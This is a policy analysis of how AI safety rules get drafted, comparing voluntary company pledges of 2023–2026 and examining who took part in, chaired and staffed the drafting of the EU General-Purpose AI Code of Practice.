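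Congress added little to the White House's faint threat of law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Speaker of the House called consensus on legislation "elusive". Existing laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise could count as deception. But Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. OpenAI also faces a class action over a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, so courts may impose costs that the accord does not.

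President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second pledge, the Paris Call, on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people took part, many by video. The text on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page does not name its drafters. The list of signatories is also uncertain. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, whereas Stanciuc counts six states and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

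The wording of the Paris Call varies in firmness. Developers "commit" to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could satisfy that clause by carrying on as before. Developers merely "acknowledge" the risk that others will strip the safeguards from a model, and they "recognize the importance" of internal testing and of reporting lines that protect their researchers.

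Another clause commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The effect of this clause, which sounds like the strongest in the document, depends on where a company operates. Companies already have to follow any binding standards, and the clause requires nothing where no authority has set or recognised standards. Signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format. This could help outsiders, although the text has no rule on who decides what is sensitive.

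The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December came out of about eleven weeks of confidential talks. They are mostly statements of value, for example that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), citing Politico, reports that each principle also has "practical implications". One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI contributes to the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. This is specific enough for a journalist to check a company's product against it, but no body is responsible for checking.

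| Pledge | Drafter | Time taken | Companies | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | White House officials and companies | 11 weeks from the first meeting with chief executives | 7, later 16 | Public reports and the marking of content |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments, with companies | Unclear | 16, later 20 | Whether a framework exists, when it appeared and what it contains |
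| White House accord, 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from others, by press accounts | About a week | 6 | Whether a company has an auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Unclear; hosted by the French president | Unclear | 9 or 10 | Evaluation findings, if companies publish them |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Ditchley Foundation | About 11 weeks | Unclear who signed | Very little |

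On external evaluation, an accord that a company reportedly drafted in a week scores higher on the six-question scale than a text that nine governments signed, which is slightly surprising. The accord's clause on auditors scored three points at signing, for a firm commitment, no softening words and an independent test, and gained a fourth when the companies accepted a deadline of 31 December. The Paris Call's clause scores two because of its qualifiers. The Dumfries House principle on transparency scores none because it states only what AI "should" be. However, the scale does not take into account that the accord's auditors test companies only against the companies' own intentions.

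Companies could also choose among the pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. When hosts negotiate pledges separately, a company can point to the pledge it has signed and avoid the one it likes less.

### The case for quick pledges and the case against them

The best argument for these pledges is that they can produce something while legislation is stuck. The EU AI Code took a year to draft, on top of the years spent on the AI Act, whereas the accord took about a week. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor interviewed by Rugaber and colleagues, thought it balanced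 regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

A chief executive's signature can also help people inside the company. A safety team that wants money for an outside audit can cite the chief executive's promise to the president. This effect is plausible but hard to observe. Similarly, Thesis9 says the Dumfries House Principles give campaigners and regulators a text to quote when a company does the opposite.

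Supporters also describe pledges as a first step, but the record is mixed. Three months after the 2023 White House commitments, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. But the EU AI Code later turned the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul into a commitment backed by law. The companies in the accord have already agreed to add deadlines. They did so shortly before a new Congress led by Democrats, which LaCasse expects to take up AI safety again. The prospect of legislation may have encouraged them to agree, but the administration's task force might have set dates anyway.

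Critics object most often to the lack of enforcement. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm, as Duball reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but argued that companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. Research on Responsible Care partly supports these critics. It suggests that a pledge without penalties may not improve the average signatory's behavior, but it does not show that pledges delay better laws. Whether they do depends on how likely a law was without the pledge.

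The other main criticism is that the pledges set no shared risk limits. Such a limit might bar signatories from releasing any model whose ability to help build biological weapons exceeds an agreed level. The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points to the absence of shared limits. The lack of shared limits seems the more serious gap, because it would remain even if every company kept its word. A company that sets itself a strict limit can lose customers to a rival with a looser one, and both can truthfully say that they are complying.

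Shared limits are hard to negotiate quickly, though. Companies would have to agree on how to measure a dangerous capability and then accept that the limit might stop their own next product. A host who wants signatures the same day will probably leave such limits out. Direct negotiation may work better for measures a company can simply set up, such as an audit or a board committee, with a slower process to decide what the auditors should look for.

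### The proposed industry standards body

Three of the leading companies are trying to build an institution that could do some of this work. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body for AI, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States.

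FINRA is private but depends heavily on the state. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and approves most of its rules. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the industry. An AI body without a similar law would have few of these powers. A company could stay out, or leave when a standard became inconvenient, and expulsion would do it little harm unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. Without such pressure, the body would be more like Responsible Care than FINRA.

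The companies could still make the body stronger by how they set it up. The open letter on corporate standards recommends that industry should have no say in choosing other groups' representatives, and that standards bodies should explain why they rejected particular comments. It also recommends that these bodies define their categories of participants precisely, so that people with commercial interests do not count as independent. An AI standards body would need such rules more than most, because few people understand the most advanced models well without having worked for the companies that make them.

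The body could also fill a gap in the White House accord, which leaves auditors to start work without common criteria. A standard for adequate controls would let them judge companies against something other than the companies' own intentions. If the same companies write that standard with no outside members and no regulator to approve it, they will again be setting their own test, although each would at least have to persuade its competitors to accept it.

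## Deciding who takes part and with what access

Even in an open process, the convener has to decide who is eligible, how many places each group gets and which meetings each group may attend. A seat lets a participant receive and comment on drafts, but a participant can hold one for a year without anything they say changing the text.

### Who could join the EU AI Code

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* opened on 30 July 2024 and set different conditions for each group. Applicants had until 25 August, less than four weeks during the summer holidays.

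| Group | Conditions for a place | Plenary and working groups | Regular workshops with the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Existing or planned operations in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Companies that build on others' models, and other industry bodies | Existing or planned operations in the EU; a legitimate interest | Yes | No |
| Academics and other independent experts | Relevant expertise; no presence in the EU needed | Yes, as individuals | No |
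| Civil society and rightsholders' organisations | Presence in the EU; a legitimate interest; representative of an affected group | Yes | No |

Under these conditions, a provider could represent itself, but a single publisher needed an organisation to represent it. American human rights groups needed a presence in the EU to join, although American professors did not. A company could take part both in its own name and through its trade association. Participants were unpaid, which is a bigger obstacle for a charity with one policy officer than for a company with a Brussels office.

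The AI Office set no quotas. Everyone who met the conditions could join any of the four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, mitigating those risks, and companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, the meeting of all participants, on 30 September 2024. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, put industry's share at roughly 20%.

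That is a small share by the standards of technical rule-making. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the European bodies that write harmonised standards for AI as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but few would dispute that companies find it easier than charities to send engineers to years of committee meetings.

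### Why a share of seats is not a share of influence

The choice of participants matters most when they vote. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers and gives each a third of the votes. The economic chamber's share would stay the same even if a hundred more timber companies joined.

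The AI Office asked participants in the EU AI Code to look for common ground, and the chairs were to "synthesise" their comments into the next draft. Participants did not vote on the text, so the four fifths from outside industry could not outvote the rest. They could send more comments, but one conversation with a chair might influence the draft more than fifty written submissions, especially if the chair could ask questions.

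The majority was also divided. Caroli distinguished groups worried about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, consumer and human rights organisations concerned with privacy and discrimination, and rightsholders seeking to enforce copyright. A gain for one group did little for the others. Industry was divided too, between providers of the largest models, smaller providers, companies that build on other people's models and the open-source community. But most of industry could agree that a draft asked too much, and it is easier to keep a coalition together to remove text than to add it.

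### What the campaign groups found, and what the documents confirm

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, published an investigation of access to the drafting. The Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews, several anonymous, and confidential lobby papers. It argues that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and used them to weaken the code.

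Providers' most important advantage was a series of workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European invitees included Mistral AI from France and SiloAI from Finland. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Some of them represented European corporations and small businesses, so restricting access to providers excluded much of industry.

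The AI Office had announced this arrangement from the start, in a call that promised providers dedicated workshops in each drafting round because they were the code's main addressees. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) called these meetings "crucial" because they let providers talk directly with the chairs. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson later said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The claim about channels was untrue because the workshops gave providers an extra one, though the Commission could reasonably have argued that they deserved it.

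The AI Office had also promised to share minutes of the workshops with everyone in the plenary. According to the campaign groups' sources, participants never received them. The Commission appears to hold about five sets of workshop minutes, based on a researcher's document request published on AsktheEU, but the correspondence does not show whether anyone circulated them during the drafting. Even if the AI Office did share them, they would have been of limited use. It had promised only "high-level" minutes, and the workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A civil society group could have learned that providers objected to external evaluation, but not which providers objected or whether a competitor already used it.

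The larger meetings left little room for discussion. The call had said that participants could comment during working group meetings or in writing afterwards, but by the campaign groups' account, participants submitted questions beforehand through the online tool Slido and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. There was no chat, participants could not unmute themselves, and they reacted to speakers with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, sometimes before they had received the document under discussion.

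A meeting with hundreds of people needs some way to choose questions, and a vote is at least transparent, but it favours subjects that many participants already care about. A precise question about how to test whether a model can help build a pathogen might be very important but get few votes. Sources also told the campaign groups that the AI Office sometimes sidestepped controversial questions, though no public document confirms or refutes this.

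Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. The official timetable is consistent with this account. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood at the end of March 2025, lists provider workshops in January and a fourth set in late March, but no workshop for civil society.

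Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards. The council endorsed the investigation in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), but it had been one of the sources, so its endorsement is not independent confirmation.

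The campaign groups therefore have a solid case that access was unequal, but a less solid one that access to the workshops weakened the code. Their best evidence of influence is that Google and Microsoft, in papers they sent to member states, used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. But the argument could have reached the chairs through governments, the workshops or ordinary comments, and the chairs might have had their own reasons for accepting it.

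### The case for giving providers more access

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that "other stakeholders" heavily outweighed model developers. If the reported list is right, a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were providers, the companies whose conduct the code would govern. On this view, the workshops gave providers some of the weight they lacked in the plenary. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, which took a critical interest in the process, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

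Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up the code, while others may "support" the process. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for a trade association of technology companies, Padova and Thess (2024) concluded that providers should get more opportunities to speak and that their input should carry more weight. The difference in wording supports the first conclusion. It gives less support to the second, because a right to help write a text does not settle whose view should prevail when participants disagree.

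Padova and Thess also argued that providers know best which rules are workable. The AI Office was only a few months old at the time and had yet to recruit many of its planned 140 staff. Drafters who never talk to companies will make more mistakes about what is workable, and Caroli's reading of the second draft suggests that such mistakes were a real problem. One measure suggested that signatories consider assigning more engineers to safety research without increasing existing researchers' workload, which she thought feasible only for large companies, if at all. Another asked providers to ensure that companies building on their models evaluated those models as rigorously as the providers did. In her view, this created a new duty for those companies, whose only role under the Act is to share information.

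More broadly, she noted that civil society and independent experts substantially outnumbered industry, and warned that a code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy and would become a "void and purposeless exercise". If companies declined to sign, the drafters would have produced a strict text that hardly anyone used, and lost the chance to settle disputed questions with the people who understood the technology. This is a serious objection for a voluntary code, and pointing out that industry is self-interested does not answer it.

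Still, her argument supports consulting companies more than it supports consulting them separately. Providers could have explained what was impractical in front of other experts. A company might reasonably refuse to discuss commercially sensitive details, such as how it protects its model weights, in front of rivals or campaigners. But a provider does not need a private meeting to object to sharing a summary of its copyright policy.

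Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company is unable to take a measure or would just prefer not to. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, recall that Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", and that it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. A convener can ask for feasibility objections in writing, publish them without trade secrets and have an independent engineer assess them. Providers that already take the disputed measure can then say so. Holding a civil society workshop in every round would also have been a small burden for the AI Office compared with the suspicion that the single late one caused.

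### Access outside the official programme

Governments also had access to the drafters. A subgroup of the AI Board met the chairs during the drafting, and member states could comment on the text. In a letter to the French Senate, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it had passed the Senate's opinion, which was largely about copyright, to the experts before they finished. A rightsholders' group that could not get a question through Slido could still reach the chairs through a national parliament. Companies also went through governments, and most can afford to lobby in more capitals than a writers' association can.

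Access may have become more unequal near the end of the drafting. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest text only to them. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have been well informed, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no documents for this claim. If it is correct, these meetings probably gave the companies a greater advantage than the workshops did, because everyone could respond to a published draft, but nobody else could answer objections to a text they had not seen.

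WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had criticised the third draft. Its paper *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* called the final version more balanced than earlier ones, but criticised what it called a closed-door process with industry. The code therefore does not appear to have weakened steadily, even though companies had private access. They may still have prevented a stricter final text, or the chairs may have listened to them and still sided with their critics on some points.

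### Does a broader membership produce stricter standards?

Researchers have compared standards that companies write themselves with "multi-stakeholder" standards, in which other groups also take part. *Global Rule-Setting for Business* (Fransen and Kolk, 2007) examined such standards for corporate responsibility and found that the label covered very different arrangements. Some bodies only consulted outside groups, while others gave them a role in running the standard and checking whether companies followed it. The distinction applies to the EU AI Code, where a very broad range of people were consulted but most had no role in decisions.

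Forestry is a closer comparison because competing bodies certify the same activity. In *Differences That "Matter"?*, McDermott, Noah and Cashore (2008) compared certification standards and government rules on specific requirements, such as protecting land along streams and limiting clearcutting. In North America, the Forest Stewardship Council's standards were generally more prescriptive than those of programmes that grew out of the industry. On the scale used here for AI codes, the Council's standards would score higher mainly on measurable targets.

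In *Institutional Design of Ecolabels*, Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017) statistically compared the strength of the rules behind a large number of environmental product labels, including how the labels set standards and checked compliance. Labels with independent sponsors tended to have stronger rules than labels sponsored by industry.

These results are what campaigners would expect, but they do not separate the effect of composition from that of the convener's aims. Environmental groups helped to found the Forest Stewardship Council because they wanted strict rules, and they gave themselves a third of the votes for the same reason. The American forest industry's association started a rival programme with different aims and a different membership. It is unclear how much either programme's standards would have changed under the other's voting system. The problem is greater in the study of ecolabels,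 because it compares sponsors, and the sponsor is usually the convener. Companies also choose which label to apply for, so a strict label may survive only because other companies can choose a lenient one.

Evidence from American rule-making comes closer to holding the convener's role constant. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and let anyone comment. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, recording whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Only business comments were associated with changes in the final rules. The association was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

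This suggests that who takes part matters even when a public authority writes the text and anyone can participate, and that open access alone is not enough. But the study was not an experiment, so it cannot rule out other explanations. Businesses may comment most heavily on rules where they expect to win, and their comments may contain better technical information. The agencies were also writing binding law and, unlike the drafters of a voluntary code, did not need anyone's signature.

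In the EU AI Code, membership and access rules stayed much the same between the second and third drafts, so they alone cannot explain the changes in the text. A better test would vary who takes part while keeping the convener and the law constant. The AI Office may eventually provide a similar test, because it has reused the basic structure of a plenary, chairs and working groups for a code on labelling AI-generated content. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, took part in that code's opening plenary.

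### Staying in or walking out

Participants who think a process is unfair must decide whether to stay. On 2 April 2025 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the EU AI Code. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* quotes its objections to "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and to the industry's "overwhelming influence". *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that the group's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said it would not play the useful idiot and that the third draft had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information.

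Other groups shared much of this criticism but stayed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying would let officials "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if groups like theirs left. Both fears are reasonable. A convener can cite the number of participants as evidence of support. The Commission did this when it described the finished code to the French Senate as a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders. Groups that leave can at least say publicly that they were not part of the compromise.

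The timing made it easier for Reporters Without Borders to leave. Participants had submitted their final comments by the end of March, and the last working group meetings on the third draft were over. By leaving in April, the organisation gave up little formal access and gained press coverage while the chairs were still revising the text. If it had left in November, after the first draft, it would have missed two further rounds of comments.

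It is impossible to tell whether the exit changed anything, because the chairs were under pressure from several directions. In the same weeks, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to protest against treating risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. Civil society participants did the same in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). One organisation out of nearly 400 could not stop the process by leaving.

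Companies could make a stronger threat than civil society groups because they could refuse to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Meta could keep commenting on drafts while that threat stood. Civil society groups could threaten only to withdraw their approval, and they had to leave, or at least protest loudly, to make that threat credible. This difference would have remained even if the AI Office had opened every workshop to everyone.

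## Choosing the chairs and the people who write the text

Nearly 400 organisations could comment on the EU AI Code, but the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs of its working groups wrote it and decided which comments to incorporate in each draft.

### What a chair can do

A chair usually decides what participants discuss, in what order and for how long. In many processes the chair also writes the first draft and proposes compromises. If there is no vote, the chair decides what counts as agreement.

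*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why states give a chair so much power. When many states negotiate about many subjects, competing proposals pile up, so states let the chair manage the agenda and write a single negotiating text. States also conceal what they would accept, because others could exploit that knowledge. Talks can then fail even when there is an agreement that every state would prefer to none. To avoid this, states often tell the chair in confidence what they would accept, and the chair looks for a text within those limits.

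The chair can also influence the code's content. Suppose providers say publicly that they can give outside testers ten days with a new model before release, but would sign a code that required up to 30. Public authorities will approve any code that requires at least ten. Both sides would then accept any number from 10 to 30. A chair who has learned the providers' real limit can write 25 into the draft, while a chair who wants to finish early can write 10. If the providers' real limit were also ten days, any chair would have to write 10. The choice of chair therefore matters most when there is a wide gap between the least that authorities will approve and the most that companies will sign.

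Tallberg expects chairs to pursue their own interests as well as the group's. Chairs know more than anyone else about the parties' positions, and they control "who gets to say what, when, how and to what effect". The article is purely theoretical, but Tallberg tested the theory on EU negotiations in a book and found that governments holding the EU presidency made negotiations more efficient and influenced who gained from them.

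A government that chairs the drafting has obvious national interests. The chairs of the EU AI Code represented no country or company, but they could hold strong views on AI risks and would want to be the ones who finished a code. They also got private information from the provider workshops. The European Commission scheduled the first workshop for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, so providers could explain their limits before there was a text to argue about.

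The political scientists Blavoukos and Bourantonis argue that a chair's influence depends on political support, the scope of the mandate and the decision rules. The decision rules favoured the chairs of the EU AI Code because participants did not vote, and the Commission maintained that it could only judge the finished code adequate or inadequate as a whole, not amend it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes how the Commission took this position after a member of the European Parliament complained of discrepancies between the code and the Act.

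After February 2025, the chairs could still write a strict draft, but they could be less sure that the Commission would defend it. That month, between the second and third drafts, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Corporate Europe Observatory recounts that Meta and Google had criticised the code a week earlier.

### How the AI Office chose the chairs

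Shortly before the appointments, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer, in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, called the future chairs "de facto pen holders" and argued that their independence would be crucial to the process's credibility. Zenner had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, and Kutterer ran a consultancy. They pointed to the EU disinformation code, which got an independent academic as chair after a weak first version. They wanted chairs who understood general-purpose models and had run European or international committees. They also thought renowned experts from outside the EU would make foreign companies more willing to accept the result.

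The European AI Office recruited the chairs through the same July 2024 call it used to invite participants. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer, and the AI Office would judge their expertise, ability to do the job and independence. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any interests related to the code. The AI Office said only that it "might" publish these declarations. The work was unpaid and would take up part of every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods. These terms suit people whose employers will give them the time, often academics.

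The AI Office also considered geography and gender, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which lists the people the Office chose.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (AI researcher, Alicante); Alexander Peukert (law professor, Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (AI researcher, Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (law professor, Ottawa) |
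| Assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald (AI researcher, Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (researcher on AI standards, Oxford); Alexander Zacherl (systems designer, formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind) |
| Mitigating systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio (deep learning pioneer, Montreal) | Daniel Privitera (head of an AI policy non-profit, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar (doctoral researcher, Cambridge, and former UK government adviser) |
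| Companies' internal governance | Marietje Schaake (fellow at Stanford, former member of the European Parliament) | Markus Anderljung (researcher on AI regulation); Anka Reuel (doctoral researcher, Stanford) |

The list gives an EU country for ten of the thirteen. Three of them worked at Stanford. None of the biographies mentions a current job at a provider, although Zacherl had previously worked at DeepMind. The biographies show less of the committee experience that Zenner and Kutterer recommended. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament and Peukert had chaired the European Copyright Society, but no biography mentions service on a technical standards committee. The AI Office had planned for one chair to coordinate all four groups, but the list does not identify a coordinating chair.

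Expertise and independence are hard to combine. A ban on financial interests keeps out people who would profit from a weak code. But someone who has studied a risk for years probably thinks it is serious, and declaring interests does not change that view. A convener can partly compensate by choosing experts who disagree with each other.

### Did the chairs' backgrounds shape the safety proposals?

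Nine people led the three groups on systemic risk. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Privitera was the lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety. The groups' drafts required external evaluation and required providers to assess the risk of losing human oversight. The chairs may have written their own priorities into the code, but this overlap doesn't prove it.

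There are other explanations. Under the call, the group on risk assessment had to base its list of risks on a proposal from the AI Office. Civil society groups asked for external evaluation, and leading companies had already promised outside testing in 2023. The AI Office may also have chosen these experts because it wanted such measures, in which case it had more influence than the chairs.

For example, the third draft downgraded illegal discrimination. The experts' biographies alone might suggest that they cared more about catastrophic risks, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory blames lobbying. The text alone cannot show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

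Tracing where each measure first appeared would give better evidence. A researcher could search the chairs' earlier publications, the AI Office's proposal, the minutes of the provider workshops and the almost 430 responses to the consultation that preceded the first draft. The case for the chairs' influence would be strong if they had long advocated a measure that hardly anyone else requested. The researcher could then check whether later drafts moved further in the chairs' preferred direction than commenters had requested. Unpublished working versions would help separate the chairs' ideas from changes that the AI Office requested.

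Even this would not show what other chairs would have done with the same comments. A convener could run a small test by giving two teams of drafters, working separately, the same disputed clause and all the comments on it. If the teams produced similar texts, the choice of drafters would probably matter less than the comments and the mandate.

### Ebers' criticism and the complaint of overreach

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the drafting procedure. He compared the code with harmonised standards, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as part of EU law. A separate regulation governs how the European standards bodies write them. Ebers expected the code to have much the same effect as these standards, because the Commission would probably use it to interpret and enforce the Act. Yet the drafting rested only on Article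 56 of the Act, which sets few procedural rules. As a result, he argued, academics were leading work that would in effect produce law. He did not dispute their technical expertise, but objected that many lacked legal expertise or experience in technical standardisation.

Some of Ebers's criticism goes too far. He wrote that member states had no oversight, but their representatives met the chairs, and the AI Board had to judge the finished text. He also wrote that the code, once adopted, would give providers a presumption of compliance with the Act, but the AI Office's call reserves that presumption for harmonised standards and says only that providers may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance. He makes a stronger practical point that the chairs' wording affects how the law works, because the AI Office will check signatories against the code.

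The formal rules of standard-setting do not make it open. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes a complaint that the European standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on AI standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings. In November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The names of the EU AI Code's chairs, by contrast, were public.

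Ebers was still right that the drafting lacked rules where they mattered most. Under the call, the final code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. The call did not specify how the chairs should weigh a provider's comment against a charity's, or what they should do if the two goals conflicted. Publishing a few rules on these points would not have slowed the drafting much.

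Providers made a related complaint about the code's content. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft told member states that the code went beyond the Act. Ebers agreed that it did so on some points, including external evaluation. The third draft required providers to obtain external assessments before releasing a model with systemic risk. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but does not require outsiders to do either.

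Recital 114 in the Act's preamble mentions independent external testing, but as an alternative to internal testing and only where appropriate. The Act therefore gave the chairs some support for external testing but not for a general duty to use it. It takes legal judgement to decide how far a code may go in such a case, and none of the nine biographies for the safety groups mentions legal training. The copyright group had two law professors. A convener could avoid this imbalance by appointing at least one lawyer to lead each group alongside the technical experts.

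### The staff behind the chairs

The chairs were unpaid and had other jobs, so they could hardly read more than 1,600 submissions closely. According to the call, contractors might help with administrative tasks such as "consolidating inputs". The Commission gave the work to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. People who dealt with the consortium told Corporate Europe Observatory that it prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone declined to specify its tasks.

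Summaries can affect a draft even if their writers try to be fair. Suppose 40 organisations ask for external evaluation, and one of them explains how to do it without exposing trade secrets. If the summary mentions only that many participants favour external evaluation, the chairs may never see the best answer to the providers' main objection. There is no public evidence that the contractors slanted their summaries, but outsiders could not check them.

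All three contractors had ties to AI companies. In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was supporting the drafting. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on CEPS's research priorities.

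It's less clear whether these ties gave the contractors a reason to want a weak code. A consultancy that installs Microsoft's software benefits when AI sells well and may not want to upset Microsoft. But Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and complicated rules increase demand for that advice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said that ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked, but neither has publicly said that it did.

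On 4 June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not responded to their criticism. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because the firms had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might harm the work.

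The groups had a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest in hiring the investment company BlackRock for a study on sustainable banking rules. Keating reported in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman called on the EU to update its guidelines on such contracts.

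No outcome of the 2025 complaint was public by early December 2026. The Ombudsman's annual report does not include it among the cases on integrity or contracts, but the report describes only a selection of the 492 inquiries the office opened that year. The complaint could still be open, or the office may have closed it without publicity. Even a quick decision would probably have come too late to affect the drafting, because the chairs finished the code five weeks after the groups complained. A convener can deal with the problem earlier by publishing contractors' declarations of interest before work starts and letting participants correct the summaries of their own comments.

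### Choosing a chair

Blavoukos and Bourantonis point out that a chair can be an outsider or one of the negotiating parties. Independent academics are outsiders whom both sides may trust, but they have no power of their own, so they cannot promise companies lenient enforcement or threaten them with a law. One warning sign is that companies start negotiating with the convener's officials instead of the chairs, as leading American companies reportedly did in June 2025. Another is that an unworkable measure stays in draft after draft because the chairs cannot tell whether technical objections are genuine.

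Public officials know the law, have staff and can speak credibly about what will happen if the talks fail. Central bankers, for example, took a leading part in the FX Global Code. But officials answer to politicians, who may care more about reaching an agreement by a certain date than about making it strict. A convener should worry if the text weakens after a minister's speech without any new argument, or if the draft mostly repeats what the law already requires.

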